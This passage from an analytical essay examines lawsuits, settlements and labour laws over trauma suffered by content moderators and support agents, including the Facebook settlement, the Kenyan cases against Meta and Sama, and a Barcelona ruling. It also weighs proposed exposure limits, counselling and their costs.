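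This objection justifies keeping some reviewers, but not many. To measure an error rate of around 5% to within one percentage point, a company needs a random sample of about 1,800 decisions. Doing this for each of the EU's 24 official languages would take roughly 44,000 decisions, which is 73 days' work for one moderator who reviews 600 items a day. Checking threats, hate speech and other categories separately would multiply the work, as would having several people judge each item. A large platform could still divide the work so that nobody spent more than a few days a year on it.

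Cases that could end with a police visit are harder to hand over to a model. They are rare and differ from one another. A company may also never learn whether a person it did not report would have hurt someone, so it has little evidence that a model decides these cases as well as its staff do. These cases are also among the most disturbing to read, so the staff with the strongest claim to keep their jobs may be those who most need protection from the material.

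## Employers' duties, injury claims and limits on exposure

Employers have a legal duty to protect their workers' health, which in most countries includes mental health. In the EU the duty comes from a 1989 directive that, as EU-OSHA notes, covers safety and health "in every aspect related to the work". The duty to protect moderators usually falls on the outsourcing firm, even though the platform largely controls what moderators see and how fast they have to work.

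Injured moderators therefore try to hold the platform responsible as well. Foxglove (2023), a British legal campaign group that supports moderators' lawsuits, argued that outsourcing lets companies like Facebook and TikTok treat bad working conditions as somebody else's problem. The platforms answer that buying a service does not make a company the employer of everyone who provides it. This is usually true, so the moderators' case depends on showing that the platform controlled the work closely enough to share the employer's duty.

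In the United States, employees generally cannot sue their own employer for negligence over a work injury, because workers' compensation insurance replaces that right. They can sometimes sue the employer's client, if the client kept control of how the work was done and used that control carelessly. An American moderator may therefore be better off if the platform is not their employer, whereas a Kenyan moderator may need to prove that the platform employs them.

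Self-employed moderators and annotators are in the weakest position. EU-OSHA says that EU health and safety law generally does not apply to them, and that current rules do not guarantee that they can have psychological harm from the work legally recognised as work-related.

### The $52 million Facebook settlement

Selena Scola moderated Facebook posts in California for a staffing contractor. In September 2018 she sued Facebook, saying the work had given her PTSD and that the company had ignored safety standards it had helped to write. Other moderators joined the case. In May 2020 Facebook agreed to settle for $52 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court decided whether Facebook was responsible or whether the work had caused the moderators' illnesses.

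The settlement covered 11,250 current and former moderators in California, Arizona, Texas and Florida. Everyone was to get at least $1,000, and people with a diagnosis could claim up to $50,000 for the worst cases. Before lawyers' fees, the average was about $4,600 a person, which would not pay for long treatment in the United States.

Facebook also promised to change its review software to play videos muted and in black and white by default. Moderators would get weekly sessions with a licensed counsellor, monthly group therapy and, in a crisis, an appointment within a day. Contractors had to screen applicants for emotional resilience.

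The experiments on altered images suggest that greyscale does little to reduce distress. Muting has a more obvious purpose, since a scream can be upsetting even when the picture is small. Neither change helps someone who reads threats all day. The published terms also set no limit on how many disturbing items a moderator sees, so Facebook could comply even if its triage system sent each person more.

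### The Kenyan lawsuits against Meta and Sama

Daniel Motaung, a South African who moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022. According to Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts*, he alleged human trafficking, irregular pay, union-busting and inadequate mental health support. About 185 other moderators sued in 2023, after Sama announced it was closing its moderation centre. They are contesting their dismissals and also say the work made them ill.

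Their sworn statements appear in Kenya Law's official report of *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). One moderator described watching one video after another from the war in Tigray. When she first saw a killing on a live video, she stood up and screamed without realising it. Another, Mahlet Yilma, said that Meta controlled the training materials, review software, work standards, moderators' pay and counselling arrangements.

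In June 2023 Judge Byram Ongaya granted the moderators temporary orders. He found that Meta was their employer, with Sama as its agent, and that Meta owned the "digital workspace" where they worked. Kenya's health and safety law therefore applied to Meta. He told the companies to replace "wellness counselling" with proper medical, psychiatric and psychological care.

The workspace argument could matter beyond Kenya. A factory owner may be liable for a dangerous machine even if a contractor employs its operator. If a review queue counts as part of the workplace, a platform could similarly be liable for how its triage software fills the queue, whoever employs the moderators.

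But the Court of Appeal set aside the entire ruling on September 20, 2024 (Kenya Law, *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others*, 2024). The appeal judges said that Ongaya had settled disputed facts before hearing the evidence, including who employed the moderators, whether they were ill and why. Those questions now have to wait for a trial. Some accounts, including Nothias's, still cite the finding that Meta was the "true employer" without mentioning that the court overturned it.

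The court also decided the same day that Meta could be tried in Kenya, as DW's *Meta could face trial in Kenya for firing content moderators* (2024) reports. Meta's lawyer had argued that Meta was a foreign company with no real or virtual presence in Kenya, and that Sama accepted full responsibility as Motaung's employer. The moderators' lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, replied that Facebook had millions of Kenyan users and that Meta paid Kenya's digital services tax, according to Kenya Law's *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024). The ruling allows the lawsuits to continue but does not make Meta liable.

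### The diagnoses filed in court

At the time of the 2023 ruling, the moderators had little medical evidence. Sama's lawyer said they had produced a single report, for a case of insomnia. The patient was Yilma, whose psychiatrist had linked the insomnia to her changing hours of sleep, a problem a better filter would not have solved, and recommended day shifts. Yilma said Sama moved her to days for one week and then put her back on nights.

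The evidence of harm to moderators is now much stronger. According to *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* (Stockwell, 2024), the moderators' lawyers filed reports on December 4, 2024 by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, who had diagnosed more than 140 people with conditions including PTSD, generalised anxiety disorder and major depression. In an affidavit excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Kanyanya said that many were still in a "precarious emotional state" about a year after they had stopped moderating.

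A psychiatrist's examination is better evidence of illness than a questionnaire, but these diagnoses cannot show how common illness is among moderators. The people examined were suing, and they had volunteered for the assessment. They had also lost their jobs, many risked losing the right to live in Kenya, and some were refugees from the Ethiopian war who had moderated violent content from it. Nobody had assessed their mental health before they started moderating.

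A court may find it easier to link PTSD than depression to moderation work. Intrusive memories have specific content, and redundancy would not cause flashbacks to a particular video. Depression could come from the videos, the night shifts, the dismissal or all three, and the symptoms would be much the same whatever the cause.

### The position in late 2026

The trial has not begun. In February 2026 the employment court postponed a ruling in both cases, according to Capital News' *Court postpones ruling in two cases against Meta* (2026).

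Another claim became public in August 2026. Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims* reports that thirty former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion Kenyan shillings, or roughly $28 million, from Meta and Sama. One of them, identified only as MAE, accuses the companies of intimidating workers and dismissing any who did not obey. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* reports that the case is before the employment court in Kiambu, near Nairobi. The claim is for about $930,000 a person, some 200 times the average in the American settlement, but this is only what the moderators have asked for.

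Collecting any award from Sama has since become harder. Perrigo (2026) reported on November 9, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that the firm was winding down and selling its assets, according to a letter to its creditors. If the courts hold Sama alone responsible, the moderators may have to share whatever is left with everyone else it owes. According to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, the 2023 group has asked for damages "jointly and severally", so they could collect the full amount from any company found liable, possibly including Meta. Whether they get any money could therefore depend on who the courts decide employed them.

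The Oversight Lab, an African human rights group, responded later that month by calling for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. In *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*, Ngugi (2026) summarises the group's complaint that workers are left to pursue a contractor while the company that benefits from their work distances itself.

Kenyan politicians have considered moving the law in the opposite direction. Thirty-five tech workers petitioned against a bill that they say followed lobbying by Meta and Sama for protection from future lawsuits. According to BHRRC's summary of the petition, technology companies had threatened to withdraw investment unless the bill passed. The petitioners' allegations illustrate why a country that competes for outsourcing work might hesitate to make platforms liable.

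### A work injury in Barcelona

Spanish moderators can get compensation without first proving that Meta employed them. In January 2024 a Barcelona labour court ruled that a man's psychiatric illness was a work accident. He had moderated Facebook and Instagram for Telus's local subsidiary. His symptoms included panic attacks and an intense fear of death, and the court found that his work was the only trigger.

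Spanish law counts an illness as a work accident if the job was its exclusive cause. The classification brings higher sick pay, and a worker can seek a 30% to 50% increase in benefits if the employer broke safety rules. The man did not have to prove negligence to have his illness classified this way, so the ruling is little evidence of whether Telus or Meta did anything wrong.

A moderator with an earlier episode of depression, or one going through a divorce, could fail the test of exclusive cause even if the videos had caused most of the harm. The decision does not bind other courts, and each claimant needs their own medical evidence. The lawsuit over Telus's later layoffs in Barcelona, reported by The Straits Times, concerns the dismissals and will not decide whether the work made anyone ill.

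### Laws against abusive customers

Support agents rarely feature in these lawsuits, but two Asian countries have passed laws to protect them. South Korea's amended health and safety act has covered what Koreans call emotional labour since October 18, 2018. Employers must ask customers not to be abusive, for example in a recorded message before a call, and train staff to deal with those who are. If abuse harms an agent's health or is likely to, the employer must let them stop or change tasks, extend their breaks and help with treatment or legal action. Employers who fail to provide this protection can be fined up to 10 million won, about $7,000. Dismissing an agent for asking for it is a crime. In October 2021 the government extended the protection to workers outside customer service.

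Japan's customer harassment law, passed in June 2025, took effect on October 1, 2026. Every employer must now have a policy on such harassment, give staff somewhere to report it and act on reports. The law defines harassment as customer behaviour that goes beyond what society accepts and harms the working environment, so an ordinary complaint does not count. Employers are not fined for failing to comply, but the labour ministry can issue recommendations and publish the names of employers who ignore them.

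It is too early to judge the Japanese law. UA Zensen's survey found that harassment fell between 2020 and 2024, but that was before the law. The survey does provide a baseline for later comparison. South Korea's law has been in force for eight years, and call centre workers there still describe frequent abuse, but there is no comparison group to show whether the abuse would have been worse without the law. A rise in reports would also be hard to interpret, because publicity makes people more willing to report.

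Both laws depend on an agent being able to end an abusive call. In an outsourced call centre, the client may decide when agents can hang up, and a monitoring system may mark down agents whose calls end without a solution, so that they lose money by using their right to hang up. The software could instead give agents a button that plays a warning, ends the call if the abuse continues, and leaves the call out of their performance score.

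### Limits on exposure, and where to put them

UNI Global Union has eight protocols for moderation work, including exposure limits, realistic quotas, trauma training, counselling and stable jobs with a living wage. EU-OSHA has a longer list of measures that it thinks could help. Most are sensible, but few have been tested on moderators, and the evidence for them varies a lot.

The British surveys, in which moderators who saw upsetting material every day were more distressed, give some support for a daily exposure limit. But no study has established how many hostile items a day are safe, and Gauthier and colleagues found no clear effect of hours. Any limit would have to be provisional, with checks on moderators' health to see whether it was low enough.

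The limit should count items, weighted by severity, as well as hours. A moderator who reviews 600 items in an eight-hour shift sees 300 in four hours. If a third are hostile, a four-hour limit allows 100 hostile items, but if triage raises the hostile share to 71%, it allows about 214. A contractor can enforce an hours limit with a timetable, but an item limit has to be enforced in the software that assigns items, which usually belongs to the platform.

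Rotation between disturbing and neutral queues is easier to introduce. The British surveys suggest that days without upsetting material may help, though rotation spreads exposure among moderators without reducing the total. The software would need to track what each person has recently seen before assigning the next queue. A team's only Amharic speaker cannot pass Amharic posts to colleagues, but could spend some days on spam.

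EU-OSHA also recommends that moderators be able to skip particularly disturbing items without penalty. The evidence for this is indirect. In some experiments, people with more control over an image felt better, and in others, people who could stop a task kept up their accuracy. A skip button is little use to someone who has already watched the video, so the software should describe each item before it opens. It should also limit how often a skipped item goes back into the queue, for instance by sending it to a specialist after two skips. Otherwise, several people may start watching the same killing before someone judges it. A skipped item should not lower anyone's quota score or bonus.

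Another proposal is paid recovery leave after prolonged exposure or an especially bad incident. One of the British surveys found a link between distress and guilt about taking breaks, but this is only weak evidence for recovery leave, and the best length is unknown. The review system could offer leave automatically when a moderator's recorded exposure passed a limit, so that they would not have to ask a manager. The system would also have to adjust for absent staff. If 25 moderators share 5,000 hostile items a day and two go on leave, the other 23 see about 217 each instead of 200, unless the software handles more items itself or delays some of them.

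Most of the evidence on counselling concerns trust. Moderators at Spence and DeMarco's company who used the wellbeing service had less secondary trauma, while those who doubted its confidentiality were more distressed. EU-OSHA wants counselling to be available at all hours and kept separate from performance reviews and discipline. An independent provider would make that separation more believable. Counsellors' qualifications matter as well as access, since one of the Kenyan claimants complained that counsellors merely nodded and listened for 30 to 45 minutes. Triage software has only a small role, which is to deduct counselling time from the moderator's quota.

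Care after employment has a stronger case than most of these measures. When Sama made its moderators redundant, it promised them a year of wellness support. Kanyanya found many of them still unwell about a year after they stopped moderating, when that support would have been running out. Abdelkadir and colleagues also found no sign that distress faded with time since leaving. Sama's liquidation shows that treatment money should not depend on the contractor surviving, so an insurer or a fund paid for by the platform would be safer.

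Kenya's health and safety act already lets the government require medical examinations before, during and after hazardous jobs, at the employer's expense. Ongaya noted in his ruling that the list of hazards did not cover digital work. Adding moderation to the list would give moderators and employers a medical record that starts before the exposure. The software could keep a matching record of what each moderator saw. Moderators would take this record with them when they left, much like a radiation worker's dose record.

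The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, restricts automated monitoring of workers on digital labour platforms. EU-OSHA says these platforms should not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state. A platform could therefore probably count hostile items, but could not scan a moderator's face for signs of distress. The directive also requires platforms to assess whether their automated systems create psychosocial risks, which could include risks from how a system distributes disturbing items. But it protects people who work through digital labour platforms, so it may not cover a moderator with an ordinary job at an outsourcing firm.

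EU-OSHA adds that companies should stop workers from bypassing protections to earn more. Moderators paid by the item lose money whenever a limit stops them working, so they have a good reason to bypass it. Hourly pay would remove most of that incentive.

### What employers say about cost, support and cause

Limits on exposure cost money because somebody still has to read the items. In the earlier example, a team of 17 moderators would have to grow to 25 to keep everyone to 200 hostile items a day. At the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama, eight more people working 160 hours a month would cost $16,000 a month. A large platform could easily afford that for one team, but a contractor with a fixed price might not. Majorel, which took over the Facebook work from Sama, told the Court of Appeal that temporary orders in the Kenyan case had put it under severe financial pressure by stopping it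 from moderating. If a rule set limits for every contractor and made the platform pay, firms could not win contracts by offering less protection.

Employers also say they already provide support. After the Kenyan diagnoses became public, Meta said it required contractors to offer counselling, training, round-the-clock help on site and private healthcare, and that moderators could blur graphic images or view them in black and white. Sama told the court it had provided professional counsellors. Ongaya treated this partly as an admission that the work was dangerous. That seems unfair as a general principle, because employers who expected their counselling to be used against them might stop offering it. But providing a service does not show that moderators could use it during a shift, or that it helped.

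Employers' best argument is that cause is hard to prove. Many people who have never worked as moderators become depressed, and in Gauthier and colleagues' study nearly a third of the comparison workers passed the cut-off for probable depression. A moderator may also have lived through a war before taking the job. Courts can deal with some of this uncertainty by asking whether the work contributed substantially to an illness, rather than whether it was the only cause.

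In an injury claim, a court would need to know what the moderator saw. Claimants rely largely on memory, while the platform's system may hold a record of which items they opened and for how long. A court could compare those records with the claimant's symptoms. If the platform deleted them, the court should be less sympathetic to its argument that nobody can prove what caused the injury.
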